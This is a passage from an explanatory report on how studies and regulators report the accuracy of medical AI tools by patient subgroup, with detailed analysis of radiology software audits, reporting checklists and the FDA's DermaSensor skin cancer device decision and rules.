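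A study that followed both checklists would therefore give its threshold, a two-by-two table for all patients and some measure of performance by group. A small change to item 30, asking for the two-by-two table in each key group, would add the error rates for each group. Items 26a and 26b would also be more useful if reported by group. A chest X-ray study that gave disease severity separately for Black and White patients could have settled part of the dispute over missed findings.

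TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts. It includes performance estimates with confidence intervals but not results by group or the threshold, so people who read only the abstract may not see either.

### STANDING Together and the data behind the groups

Researchers cannot report results for groups that their data do not identify. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) present the STANDING Together recommendations, which cover the datasets that studies rely on. Eighteen of the 29 are for people who build datasets and cover what to document, such as a summary of the dataset and the reasons for creating it. The other 11 are for people who use datasets to develop or test AI.

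Alderman and colleagues describe several ways a group can disappear from a dataset. Curators may merge small groups into "other", or remove people who do not fit the available categories. Records from underserved patients are also more likely to be incomplete. Under the recommendations, missing documentation is therefore itself a limitation, and curators should say when they lack some of the information.

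Alderman and colleagues want developers who use the data to test how their choices affect performance across groups, especially groups with worse health outcomes. They present the recommendations as best practice and a prompt for inquiry, and leave funders and regulators to decide whether to make them compulsory. The recommendations focus on datasets, so the choice of an operating threshold is left mainly to the other two guidelines.

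### What 545 studies of radiology software contain

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 published studies that had tested 252 commercial radiology software products on outside patients. They checked whether each study gave the number of patients in at least two groups and the software's results for those groups.

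| | Relevant studies | Gave group sizes | Gave group sizes and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 (81%) | 59 (13%) |
| Age | 545 | 79 (14%) | 40 (7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 (8%) | 8 (1%) |
| Any of these | 545 | 392 (72%) | 77 (14%) |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate. The figures come from the June paper. The September press release, Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), gives the impression that all 545 studies reported demographic data.

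The count of 77 probably overstates how many studies reported errors at a threshold by group. Walston and colleagues accepted any numerical measure of performance, including AUROC, so an unknown number of the studies gave no sensitivity or specificity by group.

Chest X-ray studies gave results for at least one kind of group most often, at 30%, compared with 16% of mammography studies and 8% of MRI studies. Funding from the manufacturer made no clear difference. Of the 252 products, 135 had a single study, while one chest X-ray program, Lunit Insight CXR, had 34, of which 16 gave results by group.

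Walston and colleagues conclude that reporting by group has not become more common, but their evidence is fairly weak. The odds that a study gave results by group rose by 3.9% per publication year (95% confidence interval −4.1% to 12.7%). Over five years, that interval is compatible with anything from a 19% fall in the odds to an 82% rise. The search ended in November 2024, seven months after TRIPOD+AI appeared and before STARD-AI did, so it can't show whether either guideline has changed how often studies report by group.

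Smaller audits of other material found similar omissions. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* examined 268 studies published between June 2020 and June 2023 and found that only 122 (46%) reported patients' sex. In a press release from the radiology society RSNA, the radiologist Paul Yi cites an earlier count of 23 public chest X-ray datasets, of which 17% reported race or ethnicity. Researchers who test a model on the other datasets can't give results by race.

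None of these audits counted how many studies stated their decision threshold. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* reports advice from radiology researchers that both scientists and software vendors should state it, because a model's demographic biases can change with the threshold.

### How much an overall figure can hide

Walston and colleagues also calculated how badly a product could perform in one group without contradicting its overall result. The worst case is that every missed patient belongs to that group:

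lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of diseased patients

The published results for Lunit Insight CXR had an average sensitivity of 84%, so the program missed 16% of diseased patients. If women make up 47% of these patients, its sensitivity in women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. If Asian patients make up 14%, it could have missed all of them. (Walston and colleagues used each group's share of all patients, which gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in every group.)

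This is a worst-case limit, not an estimate of how the program performs in Asian patients. But it shows that overall sensitivity reveals little about a group that makes up only a small share of the patients with the disease.

Publishing results by group would not always be enough, because many datasets are too small to estimate those results precisely. Walston and colleagues examined 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points requires about 139 patients of each sex with tuberculosis, and 14 of the 21 datasets probably had fewer. In one dataset of 3,047 patients, only 0.2% had tuberculosis, so it would have needed about 85,000 patients of each sex.

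The other seven datasets may not be large enough to compare the sexes. Even with 139 diseased women and 139 diseased men, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity is about seven percentage points. Combining results from several studies could reduce this margin, but only if each study reports its counts.

### An AUROC check that the two-group example passes

TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI set no pass mark. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests with pass marks, for use before a hospital adopts a model. The tests rate a model as pass, fail or inconclusive on several dimensions. The Inclusivity dimension compares AUROC and calibration between demographic groups.

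The "inconclusive" verdict is useful because a group with too little data does not count as evidence of equality. But the AUROC comparison can pass a model that it should flag. In the invented example, groups A and B both have an AUROC of 0.92, so the gap is within any limit a hospital could set, but their false positive rates at the shared threshold are 36% and 56%.

The calibration half of the test could sometimes reveal the problem. Suppose each group has 100 diseased and 1,000 healthy patients, and the developers used group A's patients to convert scores into probabilities. The probabilities then add up to the correct 100 diseased patients in group A but to 168 in group B, so group B's predicted risks are on average six percentage points too high.

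However, if group B's higher scores matched a higher risk, the model would also pass the calibration half of the check, with the same gap in false positive rates. A hospital might decide that this gap is acceptable, but it would not learn of the gap from this check.

RISED also has a dimension called Sensitivity, which measures how many decisions change when the threshold moves, not sensitivity in the usual sense. In one American health survey, up to 64% of decisions changed. This measure is useful before adjusting a threshold, but it doesn't replace comparing missed disease and false alarms between groups.

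### A model table

The table below shows what a reader needs, using the invented example with 100 diseased and 1,000 healthy patients in each group. If a study has many groups, a table with one row per group would be easier to read.

| | All patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Patients without it | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Threshold | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
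| How it was set | Before testing, for 95% sensitivity in group A's validation patients | Same | Same |
| True positives | 193 | 95 | 98 |
| False positives | 919 | 361 | 558 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 96.5% (93% to 98%) | 95% (89% to 98%) | 98% (93% to 99%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 54% (52% to 56%) | 64% (61% to 67%) | 44% (41% to 47%) |
| PPV | 17% | 21% | 15% |
| Diseased patients predicted | 268 | 100 | 168 |
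| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A clinician can start by checking the threshold, because the error rates listed below it in the table don't apply if the clinic's software uses a different one. How the developers set the threshold also matters. Here they looked only at group A, which explains the result.

Readers can judge how precise each rate is from the numbers of patients with and without the disease. Specificity is calculated from 1,000 healthy patients per group, so its 20-point gap is known to within about four points. Sensitivity is calculated from only 100 patients with the disease per group, so its three-point gap could easily be chance and isn't good evidence that the classifier finds more disease in group B.

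Counts of true and false positives show how many follow-up examinations a clinic will have to do. Among healthy patients, it will do 361 for every 1,000 in group A and 558 for every 1,000 in group B. The counts also let readers check the percentages, as with the melanoma classifiers.

Sensitivity and specificity are the figures to use when choosing between products or deciding whether a group needs extra protection. Sensitivity matters most in triage, and specificity matters more where a positive result leads straight to a biopsy.

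Patients who test positive are likely to ask how probable it is that they have the disease, and PPV is that probability. In this study, PPV was 21% in group A and 15% in group B. Both figures would be lower in a clinic where the disease is rarer.

The calibration row compares the number of diseased patients that the model predicted with the number observed. The model overestimates risk in group B, so a doctor who told those patients their predicted risk would exaggerate it, and the developers should recalibrate the model for that group. Errors can cancel out in these totals, so the supplement should include a calibration plot for each group.

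AUROC comes last because it helps mainly with choosing a remedy, and even then readers need each group's ROC curve as well.

The table should also have a row for patients whose group nobody recorded. Without it, the groups won't add up to the total, and readers can't tell whether those patients had unusual error rates.

### Which groups to report

Age, sex and race are the usual starting point, but no fixed list suits every test. Alderman and colleagues use the term "contextualised groups of interest" for people who share a characteristic that is known or suspected to be linked to worse outcomes, given the AI's intended use. The relevant characteristics would include age and skin type for a melanoma classifier, and age and ethnicity for an AI that reads retinal photographs. They need not be demographic. For example, X-ray view affected the chest X-ray results about as much as race did.

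Walston and colleagues advise giving demographic data even when researchers expect no difference, because a model may have learned to rely on a characteristic that a doctor would consider irrelevant. This is sensible for demographic counts, which take little effort to report. But if researchers test every possible group for a significant difference, some differences will appear by chance, so both guidelines' emphasis on planning applies here. STARD-AI's item 21 asks researchers to distinguish analyses they specified beforehand from exploratory ones.

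Some problems appear only where groups overlap. The 2021 chest X-ray models usually missed more disease in patients who belonged to two of the affected groups. Alderman and colleagues warn that the combined effect of two disadvantages can't be predicted from each alone. The TRIPOD+AI checklist doesn't mention overlapping groups.

Subgroups defined by several attributes at once quickly become small. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial groups make 40 combinations. A test set with 1,000 diseased patients would average 25 per combination, and a sensitivity of 90% in a group of 25 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few combinations in advance, give full results for those, and print the raw counts for the rest in a supplement.

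Sutariya and Petersen's free toolbox meval, which they used to compare race groups in Boston, can do much of the calculation. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, it provides confidence intervals, tests for differences between groups and a correction for multiple comparisons. Its permutation tests shuffle the group labels among patients many times and record the gap each time, divided by its standard error. If the real gap, scaled the same way, is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers still have to choose the groups and decide how large a gap matters.

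### Searching for hidden groups

A model may also fail in a group that the dataset doesn't label, such as patients with a certain implant. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a method that searches for such groups. They trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from Stanford, then used a clustering program to group 22,281 test images by similarity in the network's predictions, its internal features and the features of a second, general-purpose model.

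In the study's ordinary comparison, by recorded characteristics, AUROC was similar for Black patients (0.86) and White patients (0.85), but error rates at the threshold differed. Sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 43% for White patients, and specificity was 89% and 94%, respectively.

The 15 groups found by clustering differed much more.

| | Recorded groups | Groups found by clustering |
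|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Groups with a significant difference in sensitivity | 6 of 17 | 7 of 15 |
| Share of images with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the method reveals disparities that ordinary audits miss. That is probably true of some groups, but the range of sensitivities overstates the disparities, because the program used the network's own predictions to form the groups. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the network called nearly everyone positive, and specificity was 2%. In the extreme case, splitting any classifier's patients at the decision threshold would give a sensitivity of 100% in the group above it and 0% in the group below it, even if the classifier worked equally well for every kind of patient. Grouping by prediction can also lower AUROC, which tends to fall when everyone in a group has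 a similar score.

The more convincing groups share something other than their scores. Images with the same view clustered together, and tubes and other support devices distinguished several groups. One of the groups with the lowest accuracy had an unusual number of pacemakers. Race and sex were less important. Two groups with support devices had sensitivities of 39% and 15%, and none of the recorded characteristics explained the difference.

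Searching for the worst groups can also turn up groups that look bad only by chance. Suppose a classifier's true sensitivity is 90% for every patient, and an auditor makes 15 random groups with 25 diseased patients in each. The worst group's measured sensitivity will be about 79% on average. Repeated X-rays of one patient add to the problem because they look alike and are likely to end up in the same cluster, so a group of 200 images may come from far fewer patients.

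To guard against this, researchers can define the groups using one set of patients and measure the error rates in another. The worst group in the random example would then return to about 90%, while a real weakness would persist. Feng and colleagues' calibration test, which Dominique and colleagues applied to the melanoma classifiers, uses a similar split.

An unexplained cluster would be of little use in the model table, because a doctor can't tell by looking at a patient whether that patient belongs to it. It is useful to developers, who can have radiologists examine the images for a common feature. If the radiologists find one, such as a pacemaker, the next study can record whether each patient has it and report those who do as an ordinary group.

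## What regulators require, and a skin cancer device as an example

Journals can ask researchers for results by group, but a regulator can keep a device off the market until its maker supplies them. In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion. At the same time, it created a rule requiring subgroup analysis for devices of this kind. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives enough raw counts to calculate error rates that the FDA did not report.

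### DermaSensor's main trial

The doctor touches the lesion with a probe that shines white light into it and records the light that scatters back. The device then displays "Monitor", a negative result, or "Investigate Further", a positive one. A positive result comes with a score from 1 to 10, which is higher the more closely the lesion resembles malignant ones.

In the main trial, 30 primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. They scanned every lesion without seeing the result, then biopsied it. Pathologists put 224 lesions in the high-risk category, which the summary also calls "malignant". These were 90 basal cell carcinomas, 86 squamous cell carcinomas, 29 melanomas and 19 severely atypical moles, which are not cancers.

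DermaSensor detected 214 of the 224 high-risk lesions, a sensitivity of 95.5%, and gave a negative result for 281 of the other 1,355, a specificity of 20.7%. On earlier data that the developers used for tuning, sensitivity was 96.5% and specificity for biopsied lesions was 20.6%, so the threshold performed almost the same on new patients.

The doctors' own assessments had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%. The device found 28 more high-risk lesions than the doctors did and raised 453 more false alarms, about 16 for each additional lesion.

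Much of this difference comes from the choice of threshold. The summary lists how many lesions received each score, which shows what the results would have been at a higher threshold.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DermaSensor, any positive result | 95.5% | 20.7% |
| Score of 2 or more | 89.7% | 34.7% |
| Score of 3 or more | 86.6% | 49.9% |
| Score of 4 or more | 79.9% | 61.8% |
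| Doctors | 83.0% | 54.2% |

The doctors' result lies almost on the line between the device's results at scores of 3 and 4, so at the same sensitivity DermaSensor would have been only slightly more specific. Its advantage is larger at high sensitivity. The FDA estimated that doctors who flagged enough lesions to reach 95.5% sensitivity would have had a specificity of 9.0%, less than half the device's. AUROC was 0.79 for the device and 0.74 for the doctors.

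A doctor could not safely apply one of these higher thresholds by reading the score, because the score changes too much between scans. In a separate study of 64 lesions, repeated scans gave the same score less than 38% of the time for scores from 1 to 8. A negative result was repeated only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for a positive result. The FDA considered this acceptable in light of the clinical results and had the figures included in the label. The instability of negative results is still a serious weakness, because only a negative result could spare a patient a referral.

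### A positive result after the age of 70

The table gives the results for patients aged 40 and over, the group for whom the FDA authorised the device. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

| Age | High-risk lesions found | Specificity | High-risk share of all lesions | High-risk share of positive results (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | 9 of 9 | 22.9% | 5% | 6% |
| 50 to 59 | 43 of 45 | 24.1% | 13% | 16% |
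| 60 to 69 | 62 of 66 | 22.0% | 14% | 16% |
| 70 to 79 | 59 of 60 | 12.6% | 22% | 24% |
| 80 and over | 36 of 37 | 10.4% | 36% | 38% |

Specificity was 23% in patients aged 40 to 69 and 12% in those aged 70 and over. The 95% confidence interval for this gap is about 6 to 16 percentage points, assuming the lesions are independent. As with ADAE, older patients had a higher false positive rate but also a higher PPV.

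In the training data, 57% of people were aged 60 to 79, so there is no obvious shortage of older patients. The mix of benign lesions may matter more, but the summary does not compare the same type of lesion across ages.

A positive result barely changed the probability that an older patient's lesion was high risk. Among patients aged 70 and over, 26% of all lesions were high risk, compared with 28% of those with a positive result. A negative result was more informative, because only 2 of the 36 lesions with one were high risk. But fewer than one in ten of the older patients' lesions had a negative result, so a family doctor who referred every older patient with a positive result would refer nearly all the older patients tested.

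### The age limit and the 29 melanomas

The device's sensitivity for melanoma was lower than its overall sensitivity suggests. Nearly four-fifths of the high-risk lesions were basal cell or squamous cell carcinomas, and the device found 98% of those.

| | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 88 of 90 | 97.8% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 84 of 86 | 97.7% |
| Melanoma | 24 of 29 | 82.8% |
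| Severely atypical mole | 18 of 19 | 94.7% |
| Melanoma and severely atypical mole, all ages | 42 of 48 | 87.5% |
| Melanoma and severely atypical mole, 40 and over | 37 of 41 | 90.2% |

The trial admitted patients from the age of 22, but the authorisation covers only those aged 40 and over. In patients under 40, the device found five of the seven melanomas and severely atypical moles. Excluding these patients raises sensitivity for these lesions combined from 87.5% to 90.2%, just above the 90% the new rule sets for lesions likely to spread.

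The combined category reaches 90% only because it includes severely atypical moles. The summary does not give the device's sensitivity for melanoma alone in patients 40 and over, but the other counts limit how high it could be. The device missed five melanomas in all and two high-risk lesions in patients under 40, so it missed at least three melanomas in older patients. Even if all 24 melanomas it detected were in older patients, its sensitivity in that group would be at most 24 of 27, or 89%.

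With so few melanomas, the true figure could be well above or below 90%. The 95% confidence interval is 64% to 94% for 24 of 29, and 77% to 97% for 37 of 41. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* describes a supplementary study of 440 lesions at ten sites, designed to add evidence on melanoma. The device found 42 of the 44 melanomas in that study. However, dermatologists had chosen the lesions, and family doctors may use the device on a different mix.

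### Skin types IV to VI

The developers trained the algorithm on 1,067 patients. Skin type was unknown for 367 of them. Of the rest, eight had type V skin and three had type VI. The tuning data were more varied. Of 438 patients, 54 had type V skin and 16 had type VI.

The trial included 110 participants with type V skin and 18 with type VI, but only seven of its 1,005 participants were Black or African American, so it is much weaker evidence about Black patients than the skin types suggest. Because 976 participants were White, at least 99 of the 128 people with type V or VI skin must have identified as White, which fits the scale's weakness as a measure of skin colour.

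The table shows the results for melanoma and severely atypical moles at all ages.

| Skin type | Device found | Specificity | Lesions in reader study | Doctors alone | Doctors with device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 of 10 | 19.3% | 4 | 74.0% | 81.2% |
| II | 11 of 12 | 24.4% | 9 | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| III | 11 of 14 | 21.4% | 7 | 59.6% | 75.1% |
| IV | 4 of 5 | 26.2% | 2 | 72.7% | 57.8% |
| V | 5 of 6 | 26.1% | 3 | 45.5% | 48.1% |
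| VI | 1 of 1 | 33.3% | 0 | – | – |

For skin types IV to VI together, the device found 10 of 12 lesions, or 83%, with a confidence interval from 52% to 98%. The trial doctors found 8 of the same 12. The FDA takes this to suggest a margin of safety, but a difference of two lesions is very weak evidence. Even if the device found all eight of the doctors' lesions and two more, a difference that uneven would occur by chance half the time if the device and the doctors were equally good at finding lesions.

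The last two columns of the table come from a study in which 77 primary care doctors judged photographs, first alone and then with the device's result. For type IV, their sensitivity fell by 15 percentage points when they saw the result. The doctors made 154 judgements for this skin type, but on only two lesions, so a wrong negative result on one of them could have caused the whole drop. A much more reliable estimate for type IV would have required more patients rather than more doctors.

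The FDA dealt with the shortage of data through the label, where it notes that less is known about sensitivity for melanoma in skin types IV to VI. It advises doctors to base referral of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients primarily on clinical concern. This sensibly protects against false negatives, but it also means that these patients benefit less from the device, since their doctors are supposed to rely mainly on the judgement it was meant to improve.

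Overall accuracy can make the evidence for darker skin look stronger than it is. MassDevice reported that the company's analysis across skin types found a sensitivity of 96% for all skin cancers combined. Most of the cancers behind that figure are basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, but the label's caution is about melanoma.

When the FDA announced the authorisation, it also required the company to test the device further in groups that had few melanomas in the original studies.

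### Why the FDA accepted a specificity of 20.7%

The FDA considered the specificity acceptable because missing a cancer, particularly a melanoma, is much more dangerous than a false alarm. The device is also only one part of the doctor's assessment. A false positive leads to a referral, and the dermatologist can still decide against a biopsy.

This reasoning is sound about the relative harms, but it fits the trial data imperfectly. It relies on the danger of melanoma, the cancer the device was worst at finding. Most of the additional detections were probably of the two carcinomas, and basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads.

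The trial's own test of specificity was also very easy to pass. It required sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100%, which any device better than guessing will achieve. A device that flagged 95.5% of lesions at random would have a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 4.5%, which add up to exactly 100%.

Doctors who use the device do not always follow its result. In a study of 108 primary care doctors, seeing the result raised their sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4% and lowered their specificity from 44.2% to 32.4%. In the study of 77 doctors, sensitivity rose from 80.5% to 86.3% and specificity fell from 45.7% to 35.1%. If 14% of lesions are high risk, as in the main trial, these changes would mean about 8 to 11 additional false referrals for each additional cancer referred. That ratio is better than the device achieved by itself, though the doctors in both studies examined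 photographs rather than patients.

The FDA also reports that doctors in the second study corrected 248 missed referrals after seeing the device's result and introduced 49 new ones, a ratio of five to one. This ratio excludes benign lesions, for which the fall in specificity implies about 550 more wrong referrals in the same study. A clinic with long waiting times for dermatology would need both figures, because unnecessary referrals could delay the diagnosis of other patients' cancers.

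### The rule and its limits

The FDA created 21 CFR 878.1830 when it authorised DermaSensor. The regulation covers software that helps doctors without special training in skin cancer to assess suspicious lesions. Later devices of the same type can reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an authorised one and meet the rule's conditions. Testing must show at least 90% sensitivity for lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the company gives a clinical reason for a lower figure. The company must also justify the device's specificity on clinical grounds and analyse the results by subgroup.

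In March 2026 the FDA adopted the same accuracy requirements for devices used by dermatologists, in 21 CFR 878.1820. The order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 24 April. It names age, body site and skin type as characteristics to analyse, along with "other clinical factors as applicable". Commenters had also recommended analysis by sex and ethnicity, but the rule does not name either. The label must give the device's performance in all clinically relevant subgroups, describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm, and identify groups in which the device may work less well or has not been validated.

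The rule sets no minimum for any one group. Suppose a device finds 95% of melanomas in skin types I to IV and 50% in types V and VI, and types V and VI account for 5% of the melanomas in its trial. Its overall sensitivity is 93%, which meets the 90% requirement. The company would have to analyse and disclose the weaker result, and the FDA could object to it, but the requirement alone would not prevent authorisation.

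The FDA's final text also doesn't mention a confidence interval, requiring only that testing "demonstrate" 90% sensitivity. One commenter had proposed that the lower end of the interval should exceed 90%. DermaSensor's 37 of 41 would have failed that test by a wide margin.

There is no numerical minimum for specificity either. The FDA's advisory panel had urged the agency to consider the harms of false positives, including their psychological effects, when it assessed performance. A single minimum is unlikely to suit every use. But the justification a company must give could easily cover only the overall figure. DermaSensor's specificity is 20.7% overall but 12% in patients aged 70 and over, and the lower figure is harder to justify.

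The order also affects how developers can respond to unequal errors. According to the FDA, changing the threshold of an authorised device would probably require a new application, unless the agency had approved a plan for such changes in advance. A company that wanted a higher threshold for older patients would therefore have to produce evidence for it. This slows the adjustment but guards against thresholds based on only a few patients.

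The FDA made the 2026 change against the advice of many on its panel. In 2022, most members thought the agency needed more information to write adequate rules for the dermatologists' devices, and some wanted to keep them in the strictest class. In response, the FDA added the 90% requirement, the duty to test across age and skin type, and a requirement for studies after a device goes on sale, though it can waive these studies. It expects companies to finish enrolling patients within about three years of the study plan's approval. These studies are probably the best chance to get useful numbers for melanoma in dark skin, since a trial before authorisation will rarely include enough cases.

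### MelaFind and a specificity of 10.8%

MelaFind, which the FDA approved in 2011, had an even lower specificity than DermaSensor. It photographed pigmented lesions in ten bands of light and was meant for dermatologists unsure whether to do a biopsy. A third device, Nevisense, measures how skin resists a weak electric current. Its results in the table come from an FDA briefing paper for the advisory panel (FDA, 2022).

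| | MelaFind | Nevisense | DermaSensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision | 2011 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Users | Dermatologists | Dermatologists | Other doctors |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| Specificity | 10.8% | 34.4% | 20.7% |

These figures do not rank the devices, because the trials counted different diseases and the doctors selected different lesions.

The FDA's MelaFind summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *MELAFIND*, shows that a device with nearly the same specificity in two studies can look more specific than doctors in one and far less specific in the other. In the main trial, dermatologists had already decided to biopsy all 1,632 lesions, and had ruled out melanoma beforehand in only 5.6% of those that turned out to be low risk. MelaFind's specificity was 10.8%, a statistically significant improvement. When other doctors judged photographs of 130 of the lesions, their specificity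 was 51% and MelaFind's was 9%, but their sensitivity was 72%, compared with 97% for MelaFind.

In the main trial, following MelaFind's negative results would have avoided 157 biopsies of low-risk lesions and missed three high-risk lesions. Dermatologists would still have done 1,300 unnecessary biopsies, so they had little reason to buy the device. It would have led to many additional biopsies if they had used it on lesions they would otherwise have left alone.

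MelaFind was discontinued in 2017, according to *Hyperspectral and multispectral image processing for gross-level tumor detection in skin lesions*. Dermatology Times' *AI Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* attributes this to low specificity and unnecessary biopsies, and *Multispectral Imaging for Skin Diseases Assessment* describes the number of false positives as unsustainable in clinical use. *Review of Non-Invasive Imaging Technologies for Cutaneous Melanoma* instead emphasises poor adoption, an approval limited to dermatologists, and the failure to secure insurance payments. These explanations are compatible, since insurers and doctors have little reason to pay for a device that gives a positive result for almost every lesion. None of these explanations involves the FDA withdrawing its approval.

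DermaSensor's specificity in patients aged 70 and over is close to the low specificity that hurt MelaFind. Low specificity may matter less for DermaSensor, because its false positives send patients to a dermatologist and not directly to a biopsy. Whether that difference is enough depends on how many additional patients dermatologists can see.

### Other AI devices in the United States

Most diagnostic AI has no rule as specific as the one for skin lesions. The FDA's main general guidance, a January 2025 draft titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that companies test their devices in relevant patient subgroups, submit the results, and describe performance in the label and the public summary. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, so a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

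American policy on demographic data has also become less settled since 2025. Under a 2022 law, sponsors of major drug and device trials must submit diversity action plans with enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but this duty depends on the FDA issuing final guidance. In January 2025, after President Trump's executive orders against diversity programmes, the agency removed its draft guidance on the plans from its website. A federal court ordered the page restored the following month. The law does not itself require researchers to publish error rates by group, but a trial that enrols few patients from a group cannot estimate those rates well.

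The FDA still requires some analysis by group, as its March 2026 order on skin devices shows. The agency justifies this on grounds of accuracy, as a way to reduce the risk of false results in patients who differ from those in the training data.

### The European Union, Britain and Canada

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general legal duty to report performance by group. It treats AI in a medical device as high risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The developer must then state in the technical documentation how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. The instructions for use must also describe performance for these groups, but only "when appropriate".

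These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. The existing medical device regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so most software that reads images is exempt.

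Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 contain no specific duty to publish results by group. In its 2024 response to an independent review of equity in medical devices, the government said the regulator was asking applicants to describe how they would address bias. BS 30440, published by the British Standards Institution in 2023, is a framework for validating AI in healthcare. It covers clinical benefit, performance and whether outcomes are socially equitable, and an auditor can check a product against it. Compliance is voluntary, although a hospital could make it a condition of purchase.

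In its *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, published in February 2025, Health Canada asks manufacturers to take account of characteristics such as sex, race, age and skin pigmentation throughout development, and to provide evidence on relevant subgroups. Like the American guidance, the document describes what the regulator expects and does not create a new law.

| | Must companies produce results by group? | Who receives them? |
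|---|---|---|
| US rules for skin cancer devices | Yes, for relevant risk factors | The FDA, and users through the label |
| US draft guidance on AI devices | Recommended | The FDA, users and the public, if the company follows it |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Yes, for the intended groups | Assessors, and users when appropriate |
| BS 30440 | Voluntary | Auditors and buyers |
| Canadian guidance | Expected where relevant | Health Canada |

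The difference between a label and a public summary matters to researchers and patients. A hospital that buys a device will see its label, but someone who is comparing products before a purchase or reviewing the field may not.

### What public summaries contain

Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% did not give their age. Readers of summaries that omit these details cannot tell who was tested or compare error rates between groups. The review covers only public information, and the companies may have given the FDA more than it published.

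By that standard, the DermaSensor summary is unusually good. It describes the training patients, separates melanoma from less dangerous cancers, and gives numerators and denominators by age and skin type. It reports that the trial included 487 men and 518 women, but the subgroup analyses it describes are by age and skin type.

The counts also reveal several mistakes in the summary:

- The printed specificity for patients in their eighties is 10.8%, but 7 of 67 is 10.4%.
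- The confidence interval for severely atypical moles runs from 91.9% to 96.6%, which is far too narrow for 19 lesions. An exact interval runs from 74% to nearly 100%.
- In the melanoma table by age, the specificities for the age bands cover 500 benign lesions, while the overall figure below them covers 913. The 500 appear to be the ordinary moles alone, so the rows are not comparable with the total.
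- In the melanoma table for patients aged 40 and over, the benign lesions in the six skin types add up to 780, but the total is 742. The rows for types IV and VI are identical to those in the table for all ages, so at least one of them probably still includes younger patients.

The last mistake affects a group for which the label advises caution. If the error is only in the type IV row, the specificity for type IV patients aged 40 and over is 28 of 126, or 22%, not the printed 26%.
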